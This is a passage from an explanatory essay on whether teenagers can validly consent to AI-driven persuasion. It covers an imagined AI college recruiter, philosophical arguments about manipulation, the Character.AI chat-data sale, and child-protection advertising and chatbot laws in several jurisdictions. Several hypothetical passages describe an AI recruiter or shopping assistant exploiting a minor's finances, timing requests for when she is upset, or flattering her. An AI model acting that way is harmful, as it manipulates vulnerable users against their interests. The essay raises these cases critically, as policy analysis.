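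3. So a "yes" obtained in this way is a weak justification for the persuasion that follows.

Layout alone can change how many people consent. In a small field experiment published in 2020, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the opt-out button from the first page of a cookie notice raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. Removing the button presumably did not change people's views about privacy. A supplier hired to deliver opted-in students has an obvious reason to test layouts for the same effect.

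Surgeons and banks write their own consent forms, and few people conclude that their patients and customers haven't agreed to anything. If consent were void whenever whoever requested it had an interest in the answer, hardly any consent would be valid. But unlike a recruiter, a surgeon owes the patient a duty of care, and a hospital has usually reviewed the form. This suggests regulating how consent is requested, for instance by requiring equally prominent "yes" and "no" buttons, and giving consent less weight when the persuader could design the request however it liked.

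A chatbot makes this remedy harder to apply because it can ask for permission in the middle of a conversation. After twenty friendly messages, it might write, "Shall I check in every evening to keep you on track?" A regulator can inspect a form in advance, but not a question the model writes for Dana during the chat.

### Inferences from other people's data

1. By refusing consent, a person can withhold only her own data.
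2. A company can infer a good deal about her from patterns in other people's data.
3. Those people can agree to share their data without asking her.
4. So refusing consent does not protect her from these inferences or from persuasion based on them.

Dana skipped the college site's optional question about her family's income. The AI recruiter still opens with free tuition, based on a good guess about that income, because students from postcodes like hers reply fastest to messages that mention money.

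According to the Center for Digital Democracy's *AI and Platform Companies Are Building an Unaccountable Persuasion Pipeline* (2026), AI can, within seconds, put a first-time user into a group and estimate how persuadable she is, often without creating a lasting record about her. Kopp argues that notice-and-choice consent, in which people read about a company's practices and accept or decline, was not built for such systems.

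The American legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that even a careful person can't judge the risk of revealing a fact, because the risk depends on what companies later combine it with. People also deal with far too many companies to study each one's practices. Dana would face both problems even if the form were perfectly honest.

In the recruiter's defence, people often make guesses about someone based on their experience of others. A school counsellor who had met many families from Dana's neighbourhood might also mention tuition first, and that could be a kindness. The system also needs some information from Dana, even if only her postcode or the way she answers the first text, and a law could require her consent at that point. Solarova and colleagues interpret the European Union's rules to mean that profiling depends on what a company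 does with data, which seems to leave room for such a requirement.

The stronger objection is to how the recruiter uses its guess that Dana's family may be short of money. Telling her about free tuition for that reason helps her. Pressing her to commit in the week her mother loses her job would exploit the same guess. Consent to "personalised messages" covers both, so it can't explain why only the first is acceptable. This is partly why the Center for Digital Democracy wants lawmakers to regulate what these systems can do and to reject exceptions based on consent.

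### What a parent can authorise

American companies must ask parents, not children, for permission to collect a younger child's data. Joel Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) gives a reason to doubt that parents can also approve persuasion aimed at the child. Feinberg, an American philosopher, argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust. A young child can't yet exercise the right to choose a career or a religion, but others can violate it in advance by leaving her few options when she grows up.

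1. Parents have authority over a child for the child's benefit, and only until she can decide for herself.
2. Her politics and career are for her to choose, as an adult and to a growing extent as a teenager.
3. Deciding who may hold her data mainly protects her in the meantime, whereas shaping her politics or career affects the choice itself.
4. So a parent has a weaker claim to authorise an outsider to influence her politics or career than to authorise the collection of her data.

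The obvious objection is that parents shape these things every day when they take children to party meetings, bring them up in a faith or train them for the family business. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, which narrowed the children's career options far more than a series of text messages would. Parents also delegate this influence to churches, schools and summer camps.

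But parents can usually see roughly what a school or church is teaching, and the child knows whose views she is hearing. Dana's mother can't follow several hundred private texts written by a system whose owner wants applications. Her signature would permit something she can barely supervise, which is a good reason to give it less weight. This objection would be weaker if the recruiter copied her into every message.

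Another philosopher, Claudia Mills, has questioned the idea of an open future. No childhood keeps every option open, because years of piano practice, for example, leave less time for swimming, and having more options isn't always better. Feinberg's right is therefore most plausible as a protection against closing off too many options. On that reading, a few months of messages from an academy would violate the right only if they led Dana into something she could not easily leave.

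The same right also limits a parent's power to refuse. A father who keeps his daughter's details from every college because he thinks she should marry young is narrowing her future too. Justice William Douglas similarly objected, in his partial dissent in *Yoder*, that the court had not heard from two of the three teenagers whose schooling was at stake.

### Hidden influence and manipulation

1. A person can consent only to what she understands she is agreeing to.
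2. Hidden influence works because the person does not understand how someone is influencing her.
3. So she can't give valid consent to hidden influence.

This argument relies on Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation, which they compare with coercion. A person with a gun to her head has no acceptable alternative, but she knows what is happening and can explain afterwards why she did as she was told. A manipulator exploits a weakness to steer someone's decision without their noticing. This can be done without lying, for example if the academy's system learns that Dana agrees more readily late at night and saves its requests for then.

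*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) identifies loss of autonomy as a deeper harm than any loss of money. This would explain why Dana could have a complaint even if the academy suited her, because the decision would be less her own than she believes.

People sometimes agree to be deceived or to have information withheld from them. A patient in a drug trial agrees not to know whether her pill is a placebo, and an audience pays a magician to deceive it. Dana could likewise agree to a form saying that some messages will use psychological techniques and that the academy won't point them out. The patient, however, knows what the two possible pills are, and an ethics board has approved both. Dana would learn much less from a general warning about techniques. A warning of that kind had little effect on people's choices in the ebook experiment by Salvi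 and colleagues.

Manipulation can also be open, as when someone plays on guilt by saying "I'd be so disappointed if you gave up now." Some philosophers therefore argue that hiding is common in manipulation but not essential to it, and that manipulators are careless about whether they give people good reasons. If they are right, hiding explains only part of what is wrong with manipulation, and consent can sometimes excuse the open kind. Dana might ask the recruiter to nag her until she finishes her essay, much as a swimmer asks a coach to be hard on her. Dana knows what she has asked for and can call it off.

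The argument is therefore the strongest of the five against covert tactics, but it does not apply to open pressure that a teenager has asked for.

### The case for letting teenagers decide

All of this gives reasons to distrust a teenager's "yes", and a legislator could conclude that nobody should contact teenagers without their parents' approval. Such a rule risks a problem similar to what Solove, though sceptical of privacy consent, called the consent dilemma. Consent often fails to give people real control, but rules that override it take away choices that some people would make with good reason.

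The best-known legal support for letting teenagers consent for themselves comes from England. In 1980 the British government advised doctors that they could, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without telling their parents. Victoria Gillick, a mother of five daughters, challenged the advice in court, and in 1985 the House of Lords ruled against her by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once a child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind. American lawyers call a similar principle the mature-minor doctrine. Under it, competence depends on the person and the decision, so a 15-year-old may be able to make one decision but not another. If a 15-year-old can decide about contraception without her mother, it seems strange to say that Dana, at sixteen, can't decide whether to get texts about college.

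The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), which every UN member except the United States has ratified, takes a similar approach. Parents may guide a child in exercising her rights, but in a manner consistent with her "evolving capacities", so their control should shrink as she grows up. The convention also gives children the right to seek and receive information, including from sources their parents would not have chosen.

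Treating a 17-year-old like an 8-year-old also does harm. She may be driving, working and paying tax, and within months she will be able to vote and sign a lease. If the law kept every persuader away until she turned 18, she would then meet them all at once, with no practice in dealing with them. A rule requiring parental permission would work worst for the teenagers who most need outside advice, such as those in care or girls whose families think college is only for sons. For a student whose parents speak no English and whose school has one overworked counsellor, an AI recruiter that answers questions at any hour in 20 languages could be the best adviser available.

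This is a convincing case for letting teenagers ask for and receive information, but a weaker one for letting others persuade them. In *Gillick*, a doctor was to meet each girl and judge whether she understood. Lord Fraser added that the doctor must be satisfied that her best interests required advice or treatment without her parents' consent. *Gillick* supports Dana's competence to consent, but its reasoning depends on the person seeking consent having a duty to look after her. The academy's recruiter doesn't assess her understanding and has no duty to put her interests before its own.

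The UN committee that monitors the convention evidently also sees no conflict between letting a 17-year-old look for information and forbidding companies to profile her. In 2021 it urged governments to ban profiling or targeting children of any age for commercial purposes, including when this relies on data about groups.

Later English cases allowed courts to override a competent teenager's refusal of treatment, because refusing could kill her. That reasoning doesn't apply to recruitment, where refusing does her little harm and she can change her mind later. It therefore makes sense to accept a teenager's refusal of persuasion more readily than her consent to it.

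### Research, testing and contracts

Under American federal rules, a university psychologist who wanted to test whether an AI recruiter changes 16-year-olds' career plans would normally need a review board's approval, a parent's permission and the teenager's own agreement, called assent. The board can waive parental permission for some low-risk studies. A company could run much the same comparison as routine product testing, sending one message to half of its users and another to the rest. The rules define research as work designed to contribute to general knowledge, and they mostly bind institutions that receive federal money. The journal that published the Facebook experiment later acknowledged that the company, as a private business, had no obligation to follow the rules.

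| Activity | Who has to agree | Who reviews it beforehand | What the teenager can undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University persuasion trial | Normally a parent and the teenager | An ethics board | She can leave, and researchers should explain any deception afterwards |
| Company's test of two messages | Often nobody, beyond the terms of use | Usually nobody outside the company | Little, because she seldom knows about it |
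| Purchase on credit | The teenager | Nobody | She can usually cancel it |
| AI recruiter's messages | The teenager, by ticking a box | Usually nobody independent | She can stop the messages, but not their effects so far |

The bioethicist and legal scholar Michelle Meyer has argued that people who object to such tests suffer from an "A/B illusion". A company may send either message to everyone without asking, so it is odd to demand permission only when it tries to find out which is better. She is right that the harm to Dana does not come from the test, and a rule requiring consent only for testing would encourage companies to act without checking the results. But the comparison still supports independent review of persuasion aimed at minors, because a psychologist with no stake in Dana's career has to justify her messages to a board, while a recruiter with a target to meet does not.

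Contract law protects minors differently, by treating their consent as provisional. In most American states, a minor can cancel a contract while she is under age or within a reasonable time of turning 18, with exceptions for necessities such as food. If Dana signs up for a $200 skincare plan, she can usually cancel it, but no procedure will remove the belief that her skin is a problem. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot's effect on adults' opinions partly wears off, but before an opinion fades, it may lead a teenager to drop a course or miss another college's deadline.

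Good teaching also has permanent effects, so permanence alone is no objection. It matters when a minor would have reason to want the influence undone, because she can't correct a mistaken "yes" afterwards as she could with a contract. Military enlistment leaves even less room for correction. In *In re Morrissey* (1890), the US Supreme Court ruled that a 17-year-old who had enlisted without his mother's consent could not use his age to get out, although the law allowed his mother to object.

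### Character.AI and consent that outlives its recipient

A teenager may trust the company she agreed to deal with, then find that another company has her data. Character.AI is an app for talking to AI characters. The company behind it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and set about selling its assets, including users' chat records.

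Character.AI users had reason to think their chats were private. In tests by two consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist promised that anything shared "stays just between you and me" (Jones (2026), *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). In a filing, a Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies quoted a chatbot saying it would not share conversations "without your explicit permission". However, the privacy policy allowed the company to transfer personal data if it was sold. The office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company updated it on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer (Smalley (2026), *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

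Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the proposed buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, did not exist until 13 November. No user could therefore have had it in mind when giving consent. The contract it signed three days later required a court order moving the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Rijo (2026) adds in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Character.AI's assurances about user consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed.

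Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of Character AI's user data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, and that the buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete data. Some of the users' chats were about self-harm and suicide. Oregon's attorney general had already obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the sale, according to the department's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

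The terms of the sale had changed by 2 December, when the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million and would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

Excluding minors' accounts is a large concession, but it probably doesn't cover everything minors wrote. A girl who gave a false birth year, as Dana did on the video app, would presumably count as an adult. So might someone who wrote her chats at 17 and has since turned 18. The buyer also gets the company's AI models, and if the company trained them on minors' chats, leaving out the accounts won't remove what the models learned. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it had established how the company built the models.

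Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in to the sale of their data. For what a minor has confided in a chat, that seems a better default than letting the chat move with the platform. A persuader who inherits the chat would know what frightened her at fifteen, and she can lose it without much harm. The case for transferring adults' chats is reasonable. The company says the buyer will keep the service running, and adult users will keep their characters and histories. Many would never answer a request for fresh consent, so a strict rule could erase records they value.

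### What consent can still do

Consent works better when it is narrow. Dana can validly agree to receive information she has asked for, from a sender she can name, if she can easily stop it. The box on the college site could name one academy instead of "colleges and academies", and explain that the academy's AI program will text her about applying, that the program is designed to encourage applications, and that replying STOP will end the messages.

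A 16-year-old can understand an agreement to receive messages from a military academy's AI recruiter, and she would not need a parent's signature to consent to it. Her consent would let the recruiter remind her of a deadline, tell her how many years of service she would owe and make an honest case for the academy. It would not let the recruiter save its requests for nights when she is upset, or pass her replies to another sender. The academy would have to ask again before sending her anything else, such as messages about enlisting directly, and her silence would mean no.

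## What the law forbids and what it leaves open

The legality of aiming a message at a minor depends a good deal on where the minor lives, who sends the message and who gets paid for it. Some laws let a company use a minor's data once the minor or a parent consents. Others forbid certain uses even with consent, and a few recent laws deal with chatbots. Much persuasion remains lawful, including some of the kinds most likely to reach teenagers.

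### Rules that depend on consent

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the American law that requires parental consent, covers only children under 13. It applies to sites and apps aimed at children, and to others whose operators actually know a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, amended its rule under the Act in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company must now get separate consent from parents before disclosing a child's data to anyone else, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC does not consider disclosure for advertising or AI training integral. A parent can therefore let a nine-year-old use a drawing app but refuse to let the app share the child's data with advertisers.

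The FTC enforces the rule. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million after the agency accused it of failing to label some YouTube videos as made for children. Without the label, YouTube could collect young viewers' data and show them targeted adverts.

In the European Union, Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the age at which a child can consent to an online service's use of her data. Below that age, a parent has to consent. The default is 16, but countries can set it as low as 13. Germany kept 16, while Britain, which retained the regulation after leaving the EU, chose 13.

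Article 8 applies only when a company relies on consent, which is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company can instead claim a "legitimate interest", which may include marketing, as long as the person's interests don't outweigh it. The EU's highest court limited this option in 2023, when it ruled that Meta could not use it to personalise adverts without users' consent.

Both laws regulate data. Once a parent has given valid consent, neither limits how much pressure an advert may apply, so they do little to address the difference between agreeing to data use and agreeing to be influenced.

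### Bans on profiled adverts

Article 28(2) of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to show people under 18 adverts based on profiling that uses their personal data, and neither the minor nor a parent can waive the ban. Regulators can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. However, the ban applies only if the platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, and the Act does not oblige platforms to collect more data to find out. Dana's false birth year would therefore probably keep the ban from applying.

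Georgia's Senate Bill 351 makes a false birth year less useful because it requires social media platforms to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to verify ages, or else treat every account holder as if they were under 16. The law also bars platforms from showing users under 16 "any advertising" based on their personal information, "except age and location", according to *NetChoice v. Carr*, the June 2025 ruling in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia blocked the law. The state's attorney general must give a company 90 days to fix a violation before seeking a penalty of up to $2,500.

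An appeals court lifted the block on 15 October 2026, so the state can now enforce the law (Manins, 2026, *Georgia can limit minors’ social media accounts, judges say*). The exception for location would still let the Georgia National Guard advertise around high schools. The Guard's plan to show students more adverts at home would be more likely to break the law if the students were under 16 and the adverts appeared on a social media platform. But the Guard's stated audience was 17 and over, an age group the law doesn't protect, and the law also wouldn't cover adverts in weather or gaming apps.

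Other American states have put limits for teenagers into general privacy laws. Maryland bans targeted advertising to people whom a company knows, or should know, to be under 18. Oregon bans it for those under 16, while New Jersey allows it for those aged 13 to 16 if they consent. These laws typically define targeted advertising as using data about someone's activity on other companies' sites, so they usually don't cover a platform that picks an advert for Dana from the clips she watched on that platform. Georgia's rule covers fewer services, but it does apply to adverts chosen this way.

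India's ban is broader, but not yet in force. Section 9(3) of its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 forbids tracking anyone under 18, monitoring their behaviour or aiming targeted adverts at them. Under the timetable the government published in November 2025, these duties aren't due to begin until May 2027. Brazil's digital statute for children and adolescents, passed in 2025, took effect in March 2026. It bans the use of profiling, emotional analysis or virtual reality to direct commercial advertising at minors. The ban on emotional analysis is unusual, and seems to cover a company that waited for signs that Dana was upset before advertising to her.

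Most of these bans still let advertisers choose where their adverts appear. Medjkoune and colleagues concluded in 2023 that neither the American children's privacy rule nor the Digital Services Act stops an advertiser from choosing videos that children watch. The FTC's 2025 amendments did not change this. The researchers also collected 3,321 adverts from 620 children's videos on YouTube. Google attributed about 7% of the adverts to the advertiser's choice of video and 25% to profiling. The sample was small, and Google's explanations may not reflect every setting the advertiser used, but the results suggest that advertisers use both methods.

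The researchers want regulators to forbid placing adverts on children's videos. A ban would be fairly easy to enforce for cartoons, which YouTube already labels, but much harder for a gaming channel whose viewers are 15, 25 and 40. Removing adverts from such a channel would also take away funding for videos teenagers like.

### Duties on how services work

Some rules govern how a service is designed, including its default settings. Britain's children's code, which the data protection regulator has applied since September 2021, covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use. It asks these services to put the child's best interests first, switch profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to, and avoid nudging children into weaker privacy settings. The regulator and the courts must take the code into account when they decide whether a company has broken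 data protection law, but breaking the code is not an offence in itself.

The code addresses the problem that the persuader designs the request for consent. A 16-year-old can still turn profiling on, but a service should not make "yes" a bright button and hide "no" two menus down. This seems a sensible compromise for older teenagers, though it depends on the company knowing or reasonably estimating who is a child.

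A 2024 law requires Australia's privacy regulator to register a similar code for children's online privacy by 10 December 2026. Until the code takes effect, the country's general privacy law applies.

Under a law California enacted in September 2026, platforms will have to remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16, or keep those users off altogether (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the definition of addictive features is so broad that the law would amount to a ban on social media for under-16s. The law would reduce how many adverts and promotional videos teenagers see, but it does not regulate how anyone chooses which ones to show them.

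### Rules against exploiting a person's age

The EU's AI Act comes closest to forbidding what philosophers mean by manipulation. Article 5(1)(b), in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company can break it without intending to. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

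The rule is hard to apply because a regulator must prove that the system exploits the vulnerability, materially distorts the person's behaviour, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Selling Dana a €20 cleanser she doesn't need would probably not qualify, even if the assistant played on her embarrassment. Pushing diet pills on a girl with an eating disorder probably would. Cases between these are hard to prove because nobody has published a randomised trial of how far AI can change minors' decisions. The developmental studies could help to show that adolescents are vulnerable, but not that a particular chatbot changed what one of them did.

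The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a lower threshold. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to make people buy something they otherwise wouldn't, and regulators must judge practices aimed at a vulnerable group from the viewpoint of that group's average member. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, without proof that they changed a decision. These include disguised advertising and directly urging children to buy a product or to ask their parents for it. An advert that tells children "Get your mum to order this tonight" is therefore unlawful, however cheap the product. But the directive covers only traders promoting products, so it doesn't apply to enlistment adverts.

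### When nobody pays the platform

The Digital Services Act's ban on profiling applies only to advertisements. Article 3(r) defines an advertisement as information that promotes someone's message, for commercial or non-commercial purposes, and that a platform presents in return for being paid "specifically for promoting that information".

If a cosmetics brand pays an influencer to praise a serum and share a discount code on TikTok, the video is not an advertisement under the Act, because TikTok receives nothing for promoting it. TikTok may therefore recommend the video to a 15-year-old because she watches skincare clips. If the brand then pays TikTok to promote the same video, it becomes an advertisement and the ban applies, even though its content hasn't changed.

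Other EU rules partly make up for this. Platforms must give creators a way to declare that a post is commercial, and the ban on disguised advertising applies no matter who gets the money. But creators have to make the declaration themselves, and Solarova and colleagues cite a finding that only 20% of influencers in the EU do so systematically. According to their legal analysis, no EU law specifically obliges platforms to detect commercial posts or to stop matching them to minors' interests. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend shielding them from hidden advertising but are not binding.

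Solarova and colleagues want the legal definition to include influencer and brand promotion, and they want to ban the use of minors' profiles to deliver it. That would remove an odd distinction, but platforms often can't tell whether anyone paid for a post, and the researchers couldn't always tell in their own audit either. A platform facing large fines might hide every video that names a product, including a teenager's honest review. Applying the ban first to posts that creators have labelled as promotion would avoid this, but it would also give creators another reason not to label them.

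### Armies, parties and charities

The same EU definition is broad in one respect, because it includes non-commercial messages. An army, party or charity that pays a platform for an advert may not use a minor's profile, just as a shop may not. Party adverts must also meet the EU's separate rules on political advertising. Georgia's phrase "any advertising" appears to be just as broad.

Many other laws apply mainly or only to business. The American children's privacy rule covers commercial services and exempts most nonprofits, so a party's or a charity's own website could collect a 12-year-old's details without asking her parents. The rule doesn't bind the federal government, but under White House policy since 2000, federal agencies are supposed to follow the same standards on sites aimed at children. Brazil's ban on profiling concerns commercial advertising, so it seems to leave out recruitment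 and politics. Most American states exempt government bodies from their privacy laws, and many also exempt nonprofits, though Colorado's and Oregon's laws cover many charities.

Elsewhere the exemptions are more specific. Australia's Privacy Act does not apply to registered political parties. India's data protection law covers the state, but lets the government exempt public bodies, which could include the armed forces, on grounds such as national security. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army's case for applying this exclusion to its recruiting chatbot looks weak, because the chatbot is meant to persuade civilians. The case looks weaker still for a commercial platform's advertising system, which also serves ordinary businesses.

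A narrow exception to Article 28(2) for crisis services might be worth having. The article stops a charity that runs a helpline for suicidal teenagers from paying a platform to find those whose activity suggests distress. A general exception for non-commercial senders would be much harder to defend, because it would also let an army look for teenagers who are worried about money, and enlisting commits a person to far more than any purchase.

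### Chatbot laws and the assistants they miss

California began regulating chatbots with its Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). It covers "companion chatbots", AI systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell her that she is talking to an AI and remind her at least every three hours to take a break. The law has no rule on adverts.

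In 2026, legislators worked on two parallel bills that went further. One, AB 2023, stalled on 30 August when Senator Steve Padilla had it moved to the inactive file, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026). The legislature finished its regular business the next day. Padilla's own bill, SB 1119, passed, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September.

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the new law, whose advertising rules take effect on 1 July 2027. A chatbot operator may not target adverts at a user under 18 using personal information from her chats or using her activity on other companies' services. It also may not sell what it learns about her through the chatbot. It may show her labelled, age-appropriate adverts during a session, based on her age, rough location, device and any interest she expresses in goods or services, but it may not use that information to profile her.

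Suppose Dana types that she needs a new cleanser because her skin flares up before swimming competitions. The operator could show her a labelled cleanser advert, since she has expressed an interest in buying one. It could not choose an advert that exploits her nerves about the competition, or add her interest in cleansers to a profile of her. In practice the difference between the permitted and forbidden adverts is smaller than it seems, because any cleanser advert that follows her message will reach a girl who has just said she is worried about her skin.

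The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a stricter July version of the bill, which would have required measures to stop companion chatbots from facilitating product adverts during chats with children. The final text requires such measures only for adverts that break the new rules, and exempts recommendations that a user "explicitly requests". If Dana asks which cleanser to buy, a brand that has paid for the chatbot to name it could argue that the reply is an exempt recommendation. The operator would still have to label "any advertising", but the bill doesn't define "advertising", so a court may have to settle the argument.

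The ban on targeting has no exception for parental consent. Parents can change other protections, such as a two-hour daily limit and a default that stops the chatbot from drawing on earlier conversations. The law also requires reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from claiming to have emotions, flattering a child excessively or telling her she must spend money to keep the relationship going. This requirement limits how a chatbot may persuade, which a ban on profiling would not.

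Enforcement will depend mostly on public prosecutors, who can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child can sue over some violations, but can claim a financial loss only if it exceeds $1,000, so a teenager persuaded to buy one bottle of cleanser could not sue to recover the money.

SB 1119 also seems to leave a timing gap. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors without delaying the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so those duties would lapse six months before most of their replacements begin. SB 243's suicide-prevention rules, which protect users of all ages, stay in place.

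Georgia's chatbot law will also start on 1 July 2027. The governor had signed it by 15 May 2026, as the Georgia Senate's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540 to Protect Children* (2026) records. It bars some of the same tactics, such as excessive praise and appeals to spend money to keep the relationship. But the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* defines a companion chatbot narrowly, as one that simulates a human relationship by doing all three of the following things, which are remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. The law has no rule on adverts.

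Dana's skincare assistant could escape both states' laws. California's law exempts bots used only for customer service, and Georgia's exempts customer-service bots that either don't sustain a relationship or aren't designed to create emotional attachment. A brand would say its assistant answers product questions. A court might disagree if the assistant asks how Dana is feeling and brings up her swimming a month later, but the brand can avoid Georgia's law by not letting the assistant keep information from past conversations.

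Laws written for platforms don't cover AI assistants well either. Georgia's SB 351 applies to forums where people create profiles, upload posts and connect with one another, and it exempts online shops. The Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information provided by its users and distributes it to the public, whereas a chatbot's reply goes to one person. An assistant inside a messaging app is harder to classify because the same company may run both a public feed and a private chat.

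An AI recruiter that remembered Dana's races and wished her luck for months might count as a companion chatbot under California law. Even then, a state generally can't regulate how a federal military academy operates. It may be easier for the state to regulate the company that supplies the recruiter, but courts would have to decide how much of the academy's protection from state law extends to that company.

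General law still applies where the special rules stop. The FTC can act against a company whose chatbot deceives customers, and in Europe the GDPR and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive cover a shop's AI assistant as well as its website. Regulators can use these laws after a teenager complains, but a company can't tell from them beforehand whether an assistant may use a 16-year-old's embarrassment to sell her something.

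### The free-speech objection

In the United States, any of these rules can be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. It protects advertising less strongly than political or artistic speech. Under a test the Supreme Court set in 1980, the government can restrict truthful adverts for lawful products only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

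*Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001) shows how a law to protect children can fail this test. Massachusetts had banned outdoor tobacco adverts within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The companies estimated that the ban covered about 90% of the land in the state's three largest cities. A federal statute already prevented the state from applying the ban to cigarettes, and the court struck it down for cigars and smokeless tobacco because it also kept lawful information from adults. The court also rejected a rule that kept indoor adverts at least five feet off the floor, because children could look up and see them.

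In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to anyone under 18. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the court, accepted that states may protect children, but said this did not give states a "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". A 16-year-old therefore has a constitutional interest in hearing from a political party or a college, even if a legislature thinks she should wait.

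The Georgia district judge relied heavily on *Brown* when she blocked SB 351. The law had 22 exemptions, so a 14-year-old could open a Gmail account but not a YouTube account without a parent's consent, although Google owns both. Checking ages would also burden adults who want to speak anonymously. She found the advertising rule unconstitutional mainly because it depended on the law's definition of a social media platform, which in her view singled out certain kinds of content.

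The appeals court reversed the lower court without deciding whether limits on adverts violate free speech, in an opinion quoted in Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). NetChoice, the trade group that brought the case, had asked the court to strike down the whole law. It therefore had to show that the law had a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones, but it hadn't even provided a full list of its members that the law covered. A single company with better evidence could still challenge the law.

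The court did reject an argument based on Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what other people post. It reasoned that the advertising rule regulates how platforms "themselves act" when they use personal information to target minors. Supporters of data rules will like that wording, but the court was interpreting Section 230 and didn't decide the First Amendment question there.

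Other recent rulings have been mixed. A federal court in Virginia blocked that state's daily time limits for minors in February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026). Florida can enforce its restrictions on children's accounts, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. Both cases were mostly about access to social media. The Texas litigation is more relevant to targeted persuasion, because in 2025 a district judge blocked the state's limits on targeted advertising to known minors. The appeal is still undecided, because on 28 October 2026 the full Fifth Circuit threw out a July decision by three of its judges and agreed to rehear the case, *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026).

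The best defence of these laws is that they regulate the use of data rather than the content of adverts. Georgia lets the army, a political party or a cosmetics brand show a 15-year-old any lawful advert, provided that the platform doesn't use her personal information to choose her for it. The law also differs from the billboard ban in *Lorillard* because it applies to individual accounts, so it needn't hide anything from adults. But a platform has to know which users are under 16, and finding out may mean checking everyone's age.

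But the Supreme Court has not treated data and speech as entirely separate. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescription records for marketing without the doctors' consent. Georgia's rule should have a better chance in court because it protects children and treats all advertisers alike, whereas Vermont's law singled out particular speakers and a particular purpose. The rule is probably easier to defend for cosmetics adverts than for party adverts, because political speech gets the strongest First Amendment protection.

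### One 15-year-old in three places

The table applies these rules to a 15-year-old girl who has given her real age and can lawfully hold a social media account, which in Georgia means a parent has consented. The army pays a platform to show her an advert. A cosmetics brand pays an influencer but not the platform. The chatbot is a separate shopping assistant that a brand has paid to recommend its cleanser.

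| | Georgia | Germany | England |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Army advert | The platform may choose her by age and location, but not by other personal information | The platform may not choose her by profiling | Profiling should be off by default, but she may turn it on |
| Cosmetics influencer | The influencer must disclose the payment; it is unclear whether SB 351 covers the video | The influencer must disclose the payment; the ban on profiled adverts doesn't apply | The influencer must disclose the payment; profiling should be off by default |
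| Sponsored chatbot reply | The company must not deceive her; SB 351 probably doesn't apply | The company must make the commercial purpose clear and not exploit her age in a way likely to cause significant harm | The company must make the commercial purpose clear; the children's code applies if under-18s are likely to use the assistant |

The law could treat geofencing differently in Germany than in Georgia. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated processing that evaluates a person's location or movements, so an army that sent adverts to a teenager because her phone was often near a school might be profiling her. Georgia's law expressly allows the use of location.

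If the shopping assistant asks for consent to use her data, she can give it herself in England, but in Germany a parent must give it. In Georgia, the federal children's privacy rule no longer protects her because she is over 12.

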